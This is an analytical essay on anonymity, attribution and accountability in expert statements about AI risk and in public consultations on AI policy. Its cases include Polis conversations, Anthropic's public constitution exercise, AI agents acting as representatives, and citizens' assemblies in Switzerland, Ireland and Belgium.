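An open letter goes further than a joint report because every signatory publicly endorses the same words. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

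A signature on a letter shows that someone is willing to be seen holding a view, but not how strongly they hold it or how many people refused to sign. In 2026, *AISN #78*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, covered one letter on the importance of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and another calling for control over the pace of AI development. Organisers can probably find impressive names for either cause, so a minister could not learn which view is more common among experts by counting them.

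A survey can estimate how common a view is among researchers. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The survey also included the many researchers who thought the risk was small and would have had no reason to sign a public statement about it. But most people invited did not reply, and respondents were paid the same however careless their answers were.

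The June 2024 letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked AI companies to let staff raise safety concerns without retaliation. Eleven of its 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. All four current employees withheld their names, but only two of the seven former ones did. The numbers are tiny, and the letter attracted people who already feared retaliation. Still, this is what one would expect if staff stay anonymous because of their employer's power over them rather than shyness.

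Two years later, some insiders did speak by name while still in their jobs. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger, its head of alignment science, publicly supported parts of the post while still working there. Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade.

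Researchers had been giving similar odds of extinction in anonymous surveys for years. Axios described millions of people discovering that leading AI researchers routinely debate those odds. Attaching names to the numbers seems to have attracted attention more than it added information, although a resignation would probably have attracted some attention whatever the number.

Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, that is, for ensuring that AI far more capable than people acts as intended. Here the name did add information, because a claim about a company's internal plans is much stronger evidence from the person who leads the relevant research than from "Respondent 12". The speaker's position matters less for an estimate of the probability of extinction, because nobody has privileged access to the answer.

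The Anthropic statements are not independent evidence either. Hubinger and Marks were responding to Coxon, much as FDA advisers who voted late already knew how others had voted. They could also probably speak more easily than they could have elsewhere, since Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most worried about AI. Staff at a company that plays down the danger might hold the same views and keep quiet.

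### Why the estimates differ

Naming people does not appear to be the main influence on their estimates of AI risk. If it were, the anonymous estimates should resemble one another and differ from the named ones, and they don't fit that pattern. The table also includes the forecasting tournaments with which Saeri and colleagues compare their own results.

| Source | Name on the estimate? | Who answered | What would have to happen | Estimated chance |
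|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | No | Specialists in AI risk | More than a million deaths, or similar harm, from dangerous capabilities by 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| Forecasting tournaments | No | Experts and superforecasters | More than 800 million deaths by 2030 | 0.01% to 0.35% |
| Grace and colleagues | No | Authors at AI conferences | Extinction or permanent disempowerment of humanity, with no deadline | 5% (median) |
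| Evan Hubinger | Yes | One senior Anthropic researcher | AI kills all humans within ten years | More than 10% |

The highest and lowest figures both come from unnamed people, and the named estimate lies between them. Much of the gap between the first two rows must come from different definitions of the event. A disaster that kills two million people, or that costs $150 billion and kills nobody, counts as a catastrophe in the Delphi study but not in the tournaments.

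The choice of average matters too. Grace and colleagues' median answer was 5%, but the mean was about 16%, because a minority gave very high figures. Saeri and colleagues report means, which give such answers more weight. Wording also affected the results. When Grace and colleagues asked about extinction caused specifically by humans losing control of AI, the median was 10%, twice the figure for extinction caused by AI in general. Yet extinction caused by AI in general includes the loss-of-control cases, so it can't be less likely. All respondents to the survey had the same anonymity, so naming can't explain either difference.

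The sources also differ in date. Grace and colleagues ran their survey in late 2023, the Delphi panel answered in late 2025, and Hubinger wrote in September 2026. AI improved a lot over that time, so the same person could honestly have given a different answer each time.

Finally, the people who speak by name have chosen to do so. A researcher who thinks the chance of extinction is 0.1% has little reason to announce it during a public alarm, and one who thinks it is 50% may fear looking foolish or losing a job. Named public estimates could therefore be higher or lower than what insiders privately believe, depending on who stays silent. Comparing these estimates with a survey doesn't separate the effect of who chooses to speak from the effect of being named on what a person says.

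Only randomly assigning experts within one panel to be named or anonymous would separate the two. The Forecasting Research Institute is well placed to try this because it already plans experiments on the wording and order of its questions and has more than enough experts. If it asked everyone for consent to publication before randomly choosing whom to name, those who refused would be excluded from both groups and would not distort the comparison.

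## Alignment assemblies and other online public input on AI

People consult an expert panel because of who its members are, while online public consultations depend more on how many people take part. Many conveners of these consultations never learn participants' names. Nobody can hold an unidentified participant to account, so a lot depends on the people who write the question, remove statements and report the results.

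### A Polis conversation, step by step

Several of these exercises used Polis. The convener supplies an opening question and seed statements, and new statements then go through either strict or permissive moderation. Under strict moderation, a moderator has to accept each new statement before anyone can vote on it. Under permissive moderation, participants see it immediately, and a moderator can remove it later. The Computational Democracy Project's *Moderation* advises conveners to reject spam, duplicates and statements that combine several ideas.

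Participants see one statement at a time, and they can't reply to anyone or choose what they see next. The software draws the next statement at random, with odds that depend on earlier votes. If $S$ people have responded to a statement, of whom $A$ agreed and $P$ passed, its weight in the draw is

$$\left[\left(1-\frac{P+1}{S+2}\right)\frac{A+1}{S+2}\,(1+E)\left(1+8\cdot 2^{-S/5}\right)\right]^2$$

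$E$ is larger for statements that separate people on the opinion map. The last factor gives new statements a head start, which shrinks as votes come in.

The formula also favours agreement. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) compares two statements with ten votes each and the same $E$. A statement that all ten voters agreed with has 121 times the weight of one they all disagreed with. An idea that its first few readers dislike may therefore never reach the people who would have supported it. From March 2025 to July 2026, a software bug gave all statements an equal chance of being shown.

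The software updates its opinion groups as votes arrive. It generally leaves out people who have voted fewer than seven times and ignores votes on rejected statements. At the end, the convener gets a report showing the groups, the statements that distinguish them and the statements that all of them tend to support.

Participants see one another's statements without names, but the opinion map can show their social media pictures if the convener turns that setting on, according to the Computational Democracy Project. The convener sees only participant numbers unless it links them to its own records, though whoever runs the server may hold each computer's internet address. Extinction Rebellion, a climate campaign that runs Polis on its own servers, promises in its *Guide Polis for Participants* to delete these addresses after 14 days. The public sees only what the convener publishes, which may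 be a short summary or the full table of votes listed by participant number.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to find out what the public would put on such a list. They asked 1,002 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

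The survey company PureSpectrum supplied a sample that matched the population by age, gender, income and region. The organisers screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. They collected no names and gave each participant a random ID. Partly for privacy, they chose not to analyse answers by demographic group, so readers can't check whether the result suited younger people better than older ones.

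The identity checks may have been imperfect. The two opinion groups that Polis found had 708 and 386 members, a total of 92 more people than the organisers report. Some participants may have returned on a second device and been counted twice.

The organisers wrote 21 seed statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote 30 times before they could add a statement. They submitted 1,127 statements, of which the moderators kept 275. The moderators had set their criteria in advance, and most were routine, such as removing duplicates and nonsense. But they also removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not do so. That was a reasonable technical judgement, yet it meant the results did not cover a policy question, whether an AI should inform on its users.

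To choose principles, the organisers ranked statements by Polis's score for agreement across groups and kept the highest-scoring ones until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. The lowest score they accepted was 0.723. With two groups, a statement could reach that score with about 85% support in both, or with 72% in one and unanimous support in the other.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this as a kind of majority rule, but the test was much harder to pass than a majority vote. According to Democracy Technologies, a news site about digital participation, 56% of participants wanted AI to prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and 25% did not. A statement about correcting historical injustices had 58% support. Neither became a principle. Even if everyone had voted on a statement and the whole larger group had supported it, about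 107 members of the smaller group, a tenth of all participants, could have blocked it. The rule protects minorities but also favours uncontroversial principles, and the organisers chose it without asking participants.

Anthropic then trained two test models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias than the other on all nine dimensions tested and did about as well as the other on language and mathematics. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

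Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), a policy memo about the exercise, claimed that the method increases accountability and transparency. The transparency claim is well supported, because the organisers published the anonymised votes and the code they used to select statements. The accountability claim is weaker. Democracy Technologies reported that the Collective Intelligence Project took no money from Anthropic and kept editorial control, but also that the public could not use the test model. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from the exercise to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, released in March 2024, but participants had no way to make the company explain why it used that principle and not the others.

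### OpenAI, Taiwan and collective dialogues

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to rank their concerns about AI, and it called OpenAI a "committed audience" for the exercise. Participants particularly wanted people to understand AI systems and governments to regulate them, and they ranked overregulation as their smallest worry. Democracy Technologies found that OpenAI's published response welcomed public input but named no specific steps.

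Taiwan had already used Polis to discuss rules for Uber and Airbnb when its Ministry of Digital Affairs held an assembly in 2023 on how the government should respond to generative AI. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* lists copyright, bias and public services among the topics. The Project expected the results to shape an "Ideathon", an event for developing ideas, and to enter government policy within a year.

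A statement archived on SayIt, a Taiwanese transcript site, calls the four assemblies held so far "pivotal in shaping AI policy", but it appears to count the American exercises with OpenAI and Anthropic among the four. Neither account gives the number of Taiwanese participants or explains how the ministry recruited them or checked their identities. Neither names a policy that changed, and the ministry's plan to use public input is weak evidence that it did so.

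In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) wrote guidelines on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. In a collective dialogue, hundreds of people answer an open question in their own words and then vote on a small sample of one another's answers. Software estimates how each person would have voted on the rest.

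OpenAI's GPT-4 turned the most widely supported answers into draft clauses. Experts suggested changes, a second group of the public commented, and a third group of 1,000 people voted on the result. Each of the three trials took about two weeks, cost roughly $10,000 and involved at least 1,500 people. The organisers recruited participants through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and matched them to the US census. Prolific has to know who it is paying, but participants saw only one another's text.

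Overall support for the guidelines ranged from 75% to 81%, and it was at least 70% in every demographic group measured, including supporters of both main parties. These figures don't show that public input made the guidelines more popular, because nobody voted on an alternative written by, say, an AI company's staff.

The facilitators had a lot of control over the content. They chose which clauses to keep and which edits to accept, and they recruited experts through their personal networks, a practice that Sackman had criticised in Delphi studies. Konya and colleagues acknowledged that biased or ignorant facilitators could damage the legitimacy of the process. They developed the process as a proof of concept in OpenAI's programme on democratic inputs, and OpenAI had not promised to adopt the resulting rules.

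### Washington, D.C.

Governments, including California's, have since begun to use similar tools for their own AI policies. California's programme is for all residents. In July 2025 Washington, D.C. became the first American city to use deliberation.io, according to the D.C. Office of the Chief Technology Officer's *Bowser Administration Announces First-of-Its-Kind AI Pilot Program* (2025). Researchers at Stanford and MIT developed the platform, which can include a chatbot to question users about their reasoning (The Stanford Daily, *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC*, 2025). The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has also used it with partners in Ghana.

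StateScoop's *Washington, D.C.’s civic engagement platform is bringing residents into AI policymaking* describes the platform's first four months. Participants anonymously answered how much the city government should support AI innovation, browsed other answers and voted on comments. The city did not check whether participants lived there. Stephen Miller, the city's chief technology officer, defended this, saying the city also wanted to hear from commuters.

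Miller also said the public could scrutinise the data, but that only his team and the university researchers had access to it. Unless the city publishes an anonymised version, outsiders can't repeat the analysis as they can with the votes from Anthropic's exercise.

*AI Public Listening Session* (2025), a November presentation by the D.C. Office of the Chief Technology Officer, describes a July session in which more than 100 residents took part in small-group discussion and used the online platform. The city reported that residents wanted a single, simple way to reach its services, and concluded that their feedback "validates" a $4.5 million investment in its web portals. It promised to share a summary with its advisory group on AI values and to use the findings to guide further investment. Residents may well have wanted better portals, but a city that reports public support for its own spending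 should let others read the comments.

The convener's choices about the platform's design may influence participants' opinions. Preliminary results in MIT GOV/LAB's *Digest 15* suggest that AI-assisted reasoning may move people towards moderate views, and that the order of comments may affect how well represented participants feel.

### What the convener and the software decide

Gelauff's study is the best evidence on how conveners use this power. He collected data from 271 Polis conversations on many subjects and analysed 119 of them in detail. The table covers four decisions that participants do not make.

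| Decision | Who makes it | What Gelauff found | What the standard data file lets outsiders check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening statements | Convener | A median of 23 per conversation | The wording |
| Which new statements to accept | Convener | Moderators rejected about 45% of participants' statements overall, though far fewer in a typical conversation | Which ones, but not when or why |
| Which statement each person sees next | Software | The odds changed for 16 months because of a bug | Not what each person saw |
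| How many opinion groups to report | Software | Recalculation gave the same number in 70 of 112 conversations | Not how the software reached its number |

The data show little sign that conveners routinely abused these powers. About 29% of votes on their opening statements were disagreements, compared with 17% on participants' statements, so conveners were not simply writing statements that everyone would agree with. Statements that moderators rejected after people had voted on them had received more passes than other statements, but not significantly more disagreement. This suggests that moderators mostly removed unclear or irrelevant statements rather than unpopular ones. But statements rejected under strict moderation get no votes from other participants, so they can't be checked in the same way.

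Polis does not tell participants whether a moderator accepted their statements. Someone whose statement was rejected may believe that it failed to win support, when no other participant saw it. If the convener publishes the full data, participants can find their statements among the rejected ones, but few are likely to look.

The number of opinion groups is hard to verify because it depends partly on the order in which votes arrived, and the data file keeps only the final state. The order matters because the software starts each update from its previous result. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes, he got more groups than reported for 33 conversations and fewer for nine. He claims only that the votes alone do not determine the number of groups, not that his numbers are better.

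The number of opinion groups can affect which statements appear to have broad support, because Polis multiplies the levels of agreement in each group. A statement that 90% of every group supports scores 0.81 with two groups but 0.66 with four. Anthropic's cut-off would have kept it in the first case and dropped it in the second. Polis also always sorts participants into two to five groups, even if they agree about nearly everything. *Computing Consensus* argues that technologists who claim AI can save democracy also produce a particular idea of what democracy is. Part of that idea is built into Polis's arithmetic, which few participants will examine.

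The typical conversation had 332 participants, so one person's votes had little effect on the results, while the convener's decisions affected everyone. Verifying identities would help keep out fake accounts, but naming participants would not make the convener's decisions easier to check. Gelauff recommends that conveners set and document in advance their rules for accepting statements, and rerun the grouping after voting closes. They could also publish a reason for each rejection.

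### Candour and status without a comparison group

None of these exercises randomly assigned some participants to use their names, so they can't show whether anonymity made people more candid. High agreement isn't evidence of candour either, because most people will accept a short, well-meaning sentence. In Gelauff's 119 conversations, 82% of statements that drew at least ten votes had more agreement than disagreement, whatever the subject. Huang and colleagues suggested, based on wide agreement among their participants, that public participation might transcend partisan divides. But participants in Anthropic's exercise did not have to choose between conflicting principles, which would have been more likely to reveal disagreement.

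Gelauff's data contain two other hints about candour, and both are ambiguous. People took about 10% longer over votes that put them in the minority. Because these voters were anonymous, the delay may reflect the extra thought that unusual answers need, rather than the fear of standing out that it might suggest in a meeting. Polis automatically records authors as agreeing with their own statements, but when Gelauff used their other votes to predict their real opinions, he predicted disagreement for 18.5% of the statements he could assess. Some authors may have posted a view to see how others would react, or the predictions may be wrong.

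Hiding names keeps a professor's title from adding weight to a statement. Some platforms also limit how often people can comment so that heavy users do not dominate, according to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026). But only about 16% of participants in Gelauff's data wrote any statement, so a small minority supplied most of the ideas that everyone else voted on. The median first visit lasted about four minutes, which leaves little time to weigh reasons.

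Konya and colleagues argue that text-only interaction reduces bias but keeps participants from getting to know one another. They could test this by running one trial with names and one without, which would cost about $20,000 at their prices. With 1,000 voters in each trial, they could detect a difference of about six percentage points in support for a statement. But most Americans would risk little by giving their opinion of a chatbot under their own name, so we could infer little about AI company staff from a small difference.

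### AI agents that stand in for people

Even four-minute consultations take up a lot of people's time if governments and companies ask for advice constantly. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke et al., 2026) proposes that AI agents take part on people's behalf. An agent interviews a person about a topic and then argues for that person's views in a written discussion with other agents. Each agent sends one message per round, and a separate "Policy Writer" agent revises a shared draft after each round.

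The researchers, from the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, first tried this with 1,000 discussions among agents representing simulated people. The agents agreed on general policy statements almost at once, much as people accept well-meaning sentences on Polis, so the researchers gave them the harder task of dividing a fixed budget among four AI safety priorities.

The agents used aliases, which hid the age, gender and occupation of the people they represented, but some agents still had more influence than others. In 5,947 budget discussions, agents moved the result closer to the preferences of the people they represented if those people had told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later also had more influence, whereas in human meetings people who spoke first had the advantage.

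Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also had more influence than those running on any of the other four models. If people brought their own agents, those who could afford a more persuasive model might gain an advantage unrelated to their arguments. An alias would hide that advantage from the other participants without removing it.

Anthis and colleagues then ran an experiment with 746 Americans. Each person joined one discussion directly, alongside four AI agents, and sent an agent to another discussion. In a third process, a single AI interviewed the person and wrote the policy alone. Average satisfaction on a ten-point scale was 7.6 for joining directly, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single AI.

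The researchers report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion on one questionnaire, about 58% when participants compared the three processes directly, and about 40% in ratings participants gave during the discussions. Agents closed 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, though one felt theirs had been "steamrolled". Eighty percent of participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

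It is less clear who should answer for an agent's statements. An agent can produce an explanation, as Bovens' account of accountability requires, but penalizing it would have little effect. The person it represents can disown a remark they never saw, and the convener can say that the agent was only following that person's wishes. Sackman made the same complaint about Delphi studies.

Each party could be held responsible for what it controls. A participant who tells an agent to exaggerate should answer for that instruction. The convener should answer for the interview questions, the speaking order, the Policy Writer and, if it supplies the agents, the choice of model. Participants could also read what their agents said and correct it before the policy becomes final, although this would take some of the time that agents are meant to save.

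That safeguard would fail in one of the uses Anthis and colleagues find most promising, discussing private information that companies and governments cannot readily share. People can't correct a transcript they aren't allowed to read. The convener would then control the question, the evidence, the agents and the only record of what the agents said in each person's name.

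## Citizens' assemblies, juries and deliberative polls on AI

In a citizens' assembly, members speak for themselves and approve the final text. The format has a reputation for openness, partly because members spend days together and know who said what, but most of this openness is among the members. The public can learn a lot about an assembly's advisers but very little about what any member said.

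### What the public can see

Under the OECD principles, according to Chwalisz, the convener should publish recordings of everyone who presents evidence, along with the agendas, briefing papers, written submissions, selection method and source of funding. But it should keep small-group discussions private, and it may publish members' identities only after the process has ended and with their consent. These limits are meant to protect members from harassment and unwanted media attention, and to stop interest groups from bribing or lobbying them.

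Involve sets similar standards. The convener must publish the speaker list, the process plan and the membership of any advisory group, and decision-makers must reply in public. Live-streaming is desirable but not essential, and only for evidence sessions. Involve also recommends getting members' consent before journalists photograph them, and asking journalists not to report the content of discussions until the recommendations are final, because early coverage could influence members.

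Assemblies can reasonably name their speakers while keeping their members anonymous. An AI company's representative who addresses an assembly is trying to persuade its members, so the public should know who that person is and what they said. Members are chosen by lottery, hold no office and seldom have the power to decide anything, though Mill might still object that they are advising on rules that bind everyone. Under the OECD principles, the convener and the commissioning authority are mainly accountable to the public, so the arrangement works badly if either fails to answer for its role.

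### Switzerland

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met for four days at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses supplied by the Federal Statistical Office. Of the 734 people who answered a survey about AI, 177 were willing to attend, and the organisers drew 40 of these in a lottery weighted by age, sex, education and political position. The weighting corrected some imbalances, such as the share of people with university-level education, which fell from 49% of the volunteers to 38% of the final group. It could not correct for other differences between the volunteers, who were 2.5% of those invited, and everyone else.

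On the first day, members agreed to keep their internal discussions confidential. The organisers named the speakers and facilitators but not the members. Members voted to rank issues and settle some disputes over proposals, but the organisers published no vote counts. They reported 20 proposals (the English translation lists 19), including a federal office for AI and a label for work made by humans.

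One proposal is for lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL as a possible recipient. EPFL's AI Center convened the assembly and co-funded it with a foundation. Marcel Salathé, an EPFL professor, helped organise the assembly and spoke to members on both days of the first weekend. Readers can spot this conflict of interest because the organisers published the names of the speakers and funders. But they can't find out whether a member or a speaker first suggested the idea, or how many members voted for it.

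The members may well have come up with the proposal themselves. In the survey before the assembly, 57% of respondents trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, and only 10% trusted technology companies. After the assembly, members rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. Vote counts and a short note on where each proposal came from would have helped readers judge whose idea it was, without attributing anything to individual members.

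No government commissioned the assembly, so no authority had promised to reply. The EPFL AI Center offered the proposals as a "working basis" for academic, institutional and political discussion.

### Ireland

IPPOSI, an Irish organisation that brings together patient groups, scientists and industry, ran a citizens' jury on AI in health care from September to December 2024. A citizens' jury is a smaller version of a citizens' assembly. *IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare* (Saintraint, 2025) reports that an independent process randomly selected 24 jurors from 371 applicants, using census data to balance the group. The jurors attended six online sessions with expert speakers, met in person for a weekend, and finished their recommendations online.

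Jurors rated each recommendation on a five-point scale from "Love it" to "Loathe it". A recommendation passed if at least 80% chose the middle rating, "Live with it", or better. If all 24 jurors voted, 20 had to choose one of those ratings, so five could block a recommendation. But a recommendation could also pass if those 20 all chose "Live with it". The scale makes it easy for reluctant jurors to agree, so a convener that uses it should publish how many people chose each rating.

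The jury made 25 recommendations, including a statutory regulator for AI in health care. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* reported that the jurors had written an open letter to two ministers. It also quoted a senior health service official who welcomed the jury's emphasis on people, but he sat on the panel that oversaw the jury, so his response was hardly independent. The letter was delivered on 21 February 2025, and Saintraint lists the government's response as pending that month.

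At least one juror later became publicly identifiable. The medical education company iheed named one of its advisers as a juror in *Shaping the Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025), after he had spoken about the experience at a public event. Naming him was compatible with the OECD principle because the jury had finished. It also revealed a professional connection to health care that readers of the recommendations might have wanted to know about. The convener could have disclosed such connections for the whole jury by publishing how many jurors worked in health care or technology.

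Ireland may also hold a larger exercise. In December 2025 a parliamentary committee on AI called for a national citizens' assembly on AI, digitalisation and technology, one of 85 recommendations in a report covered by RTÉ. The committee repeated the call in June 2026, but its recommendation does not bind the government. In Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the committee's vice-chair, a member of one of the governing parties, argued that earlier assemblies had "generated real momentum for action".

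### Belgium

Belgium organised a citizens' panel on AI while it held the presidency of the EU Council in 2024. According to the Belgian presidency's report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), the organisers invited 16,200 people, received 1,170 applications and chose 60 members. They deliberately included many young people, and 38% of members were under 25. The panel met for three weekends between February and April and wrote nine "key messages".

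Members approved all nine messages almost unanimously, but they were asked only whether to include each message in the report, which people can support without fully agreeing with the message. The organisers printed the objections without names. One member thought it would be hard to make polluters pay for AI's environmental costs, because either the developer or the user might count as the polluter. Readers can weigh this objection without knowing who made it.

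Petit and Oleart (2026), who observed the panel, were much more critical. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, they argue that it lent public legitimacy to existing policies that suited large technology companies. They report that the organisers thought members had become too critical of AI and changed the speakers for the last weekend to "re-balance" this. They also describe a moderator who cut off a member's comment about the lack of discussion of Israel's military use of AI, although an expert later addressed it briefly. They found no critical voices from trade unions or digital rights groups among the more than 40 experts who took part.

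These observations are more convincing than the broader claim that the results favoured industry. Petit and Oleart say that calls for private investment, low taxes and public-private partnerships dominated the economic proposals. Yet members also warned that monopolies give a few companies too much power, and suggested that a robot tax could help pay for retraining. Anyone can check the published messages for bias, but only people in the room could have noticed the interruption. That is a good reason to admit independent observers even if members' names stay private.

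FPS Foreign Affairs, the Belgian foreign ministry, said the panel's vision would inspire the European Commission and inform Belgian policy. The organisers had asked for a broad vision instead of specific recommendations, partly because detailed advice about AI could quickly go out of date. This concern is fair, but it is hard to hold a government to a vision. EU negotiators had also agreed on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, two months before the panel first met.

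| | Switzerland | Ireland | Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 40, from 177 volunteers | 24, from 371 applicants | 60, from 1,170 applicants |
| Length | Four days | Six online sessions and a weekend, plus online voting | Six days |
| Attribution | No members named in the report | One juror later named by a company he advised | Objections printed without names |
| Votes | No counts published | 80% had to at least accept a recommendation | Nearly unanimous |
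| Official response | None promised | Pending in February 2025 | General promise to inform policy |

### Deliberative polls on AI

Members of an assembly have to agree on a text in front of one another, while participants in a deliberative poll give their final opinions in questionnaires that their group does not see. A poll participant can argue for strict rules on chatbots all weekend, then change their mind without having to admit it to the group. Moderators of in-person polls also avoid asking for a show of hands, according to *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026). This spares participants from committing publicly to a position they would then feel obliged to defend.

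In October 2023 Meta and Stanford University held a forum on how AI chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed 38 proposals by video over a weekend. A control group of 1,108 people answered the same two questionnaires but did not join the discussions.

The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose in every country, including from 50% to 54% in the United States and from 66% to 75% in Spain. People in the control group had also expressed interest in taking part, which makes the comparison fairer. But only 39% of people invited to the forum took part, while 74% of the control group completed the second questionnaire. Those willing to give up a weekend may have been more open to changing their minds.

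Members of the Swiss and Belgian assemblies also became more favourable towards AI. In Belgium, average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, although there was no control group. An earlier deliberative poll, summarised in the Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law's *Science and Technology*, covered the use of AI to help decide where to settle refugees, whom to enrol in welfare-to-work schemes and when to grant parole. Participants became more supportive overall after learning more about these uses.

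Participants may become less afraid of AI because they learn about it, but the conveners' choice of speakers and briefing materials may also sway them, and they may want to be polite to their hosts. Private questionnaires protect participants from group pressure, but not from one-sided information. A control group shows whether the event changed opinions, but not which part of it did. A convener could test the speakers' influence by randomly giving half the groups a different set.

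Deliberative polls have since covered more specific questions about AI policy. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll about the proposals in a Colorado law on automated decisions. The poll included 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. The margin of error for the Colorado group is about 14 percentage points, so the poll could show only large differences between Colorado and the country.

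Private answers do not make a company accountable for how it uses them. In November 2025, Meta held another forum with Microsoft, PayPal and other companies. There, 503 people in India and the United States discussed AI agents. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that participants wanted to give final approval to agents' actions and to know when they were dealing with an agent. But Meta names no product or policy that it changed as a result.

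### How much the convener can hear

Conveners can sometimes listen to discussions that are closed to the public. On Stanford's online platform, which hosted Meta's 2023 forum, staff can enter any small group without participants seeing them. The platform also records each person's remarks and produces transcripts. This lets staff deal with abuse and technical faults, but the convener should tell participants who else can hear them, because they may assume that only their group can.

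Recording has spread to in-person meetings too. The Belgian organisers recorded some discussions, including small groups, to test whether AI could transcribe and summarise them. They told members beforehand, anonymised the discussions and did not keep them in the software afterwards. Some recordings used a separate microphone for each person, which gave the clearest sound but would also have made remarks easy to attribute.

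Such records could help researchers study candour. Gelauff and colleagues cite work by Kim (2025) that matched what people said on the Stanford platform with their survey answers. Similar data could show whether people argued for one position aloud and chose another in private. A difference would not prove that someone was insincere, since people often try out arguments they don't believe. But if participants consistently favoured the majority view more in discussion than in their private answers, this would suggest that they felt pressure to conform.

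### Who speaks and who has influence

One member of the Belgian panel agreed with a message about human control of AI but abstained from the vote. He felt he had hardly been able to take part in the debate, so he could not support the results as a whole. An ordinary vote count would have recorded only his abstention. His explanation illustrates that members can have equal votes without an equal part in writing the text.

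The Swiss organisers tried to prevent unequal speaking time with a "power walk", an exercise intended to make members aware of the problem. They did not report how long men and women, or people with different levels of education, spoke. In the exit survey, members rated respect in the discussions at 10.1 out of 11, but they could have felt respected while saying very little.

Stanford's platform controls speaking time more directly, without a human moderator in each group. People click a button to join a queue, speak for up to 45 seconds, and go to the back if they want another turn. This prevents long speeches, but it equalises time only among people who join the queue. If three confident people in a group of ten are the only ones who join, they can use all of the speaking time.

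The software sends a private prompt to anyone who has been silent for a while, typically three minutes. This is less embarrassing than a moderator calling on someone in front of the group. But a silence of that length doesn't reliably identify people who speak too little. If ten people take full 45-second turns in strict rotation, each waits 6 minutes and 45 seconds between turns, so everyone would qualify for a prompt even though they all spoke equally.

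Participants in Meta's 2023 forum had little time to speak. Gelauff and colleagues count 1,602 people who joined at least one small group and 328 hours of scheduled group time, which is about 12 minutes of speaking time per person if divided equally, before subtracting time for instructions. A few long contributions could easily have kept a quieter person from making their only point. Members of the Swiss and Belgian assemblies had days together, which gave shy people more chances to speak but also confident people more time to establish themselves as leaders.

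Gelauff and colleagues describe a randomised trial in Finland that compared three formats for deliberation: in person with a human moderator, by ordinary video call with a human moderator, and on the Stanford platform without a human moderator. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three, which suggests that software can replace a human moderator without changing the overall result much. However, similar average shifts do not show that quiet and confident people had equal influence.

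Influence is harder to measure than speaking time, since one good argument can change more minds than ten minutes of talk. A deliberative poll makes influence easier to study because researchers collect everyone's private answers before the discussion. Suppose a group of ten includes four graduates, who rate a proposal at 7 out of 10 on average, and six non-graduates, who rate it at 4. The group's average is 5.2. If members influence one another equally and learn nothing new, their ratings should move closer together while the average stays at about 5.2. If the average moves towards 7, the graduates may have had more influence.

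A shift towards the graduates' view in one group wouldn't prove much about their influence, because the briefing materials might have favoured that view. With many randomly formed groups, an analyst could check whether opinions moved further towards the graduates' view in groups where the graduates had initially differed more from the other participants. The same method would work for men and women, and could work for confidence if participants rated theirs beforehand. But greater influence wouldn't always be unfair, since graduates might know more about the subject.

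Private answers protect quiet people in a poll, because the opinion of someone who never spoke counts as much as anyone else's. A silent member of an assembly gets a vote at the end, but by then other people will have chosen most of the wording and options. An assembly therefore has more reason than a poll to collect written proposals before anyone speaks.

### Harassment and lobbying of members

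*Guidelines for Local Organisers Part 1*, written for people who run climate assemblies, warns that members may face reprisals for their views, especially where politics is tense. Its example is a quotation from a 32-year-old former councillor in a named town, who calls the mayor an idiot. Local politicians could guess who said it and retaliate, or guess wrongly and punish someone else. The guide recommends giving an age range and a region instead, and removing the insult.

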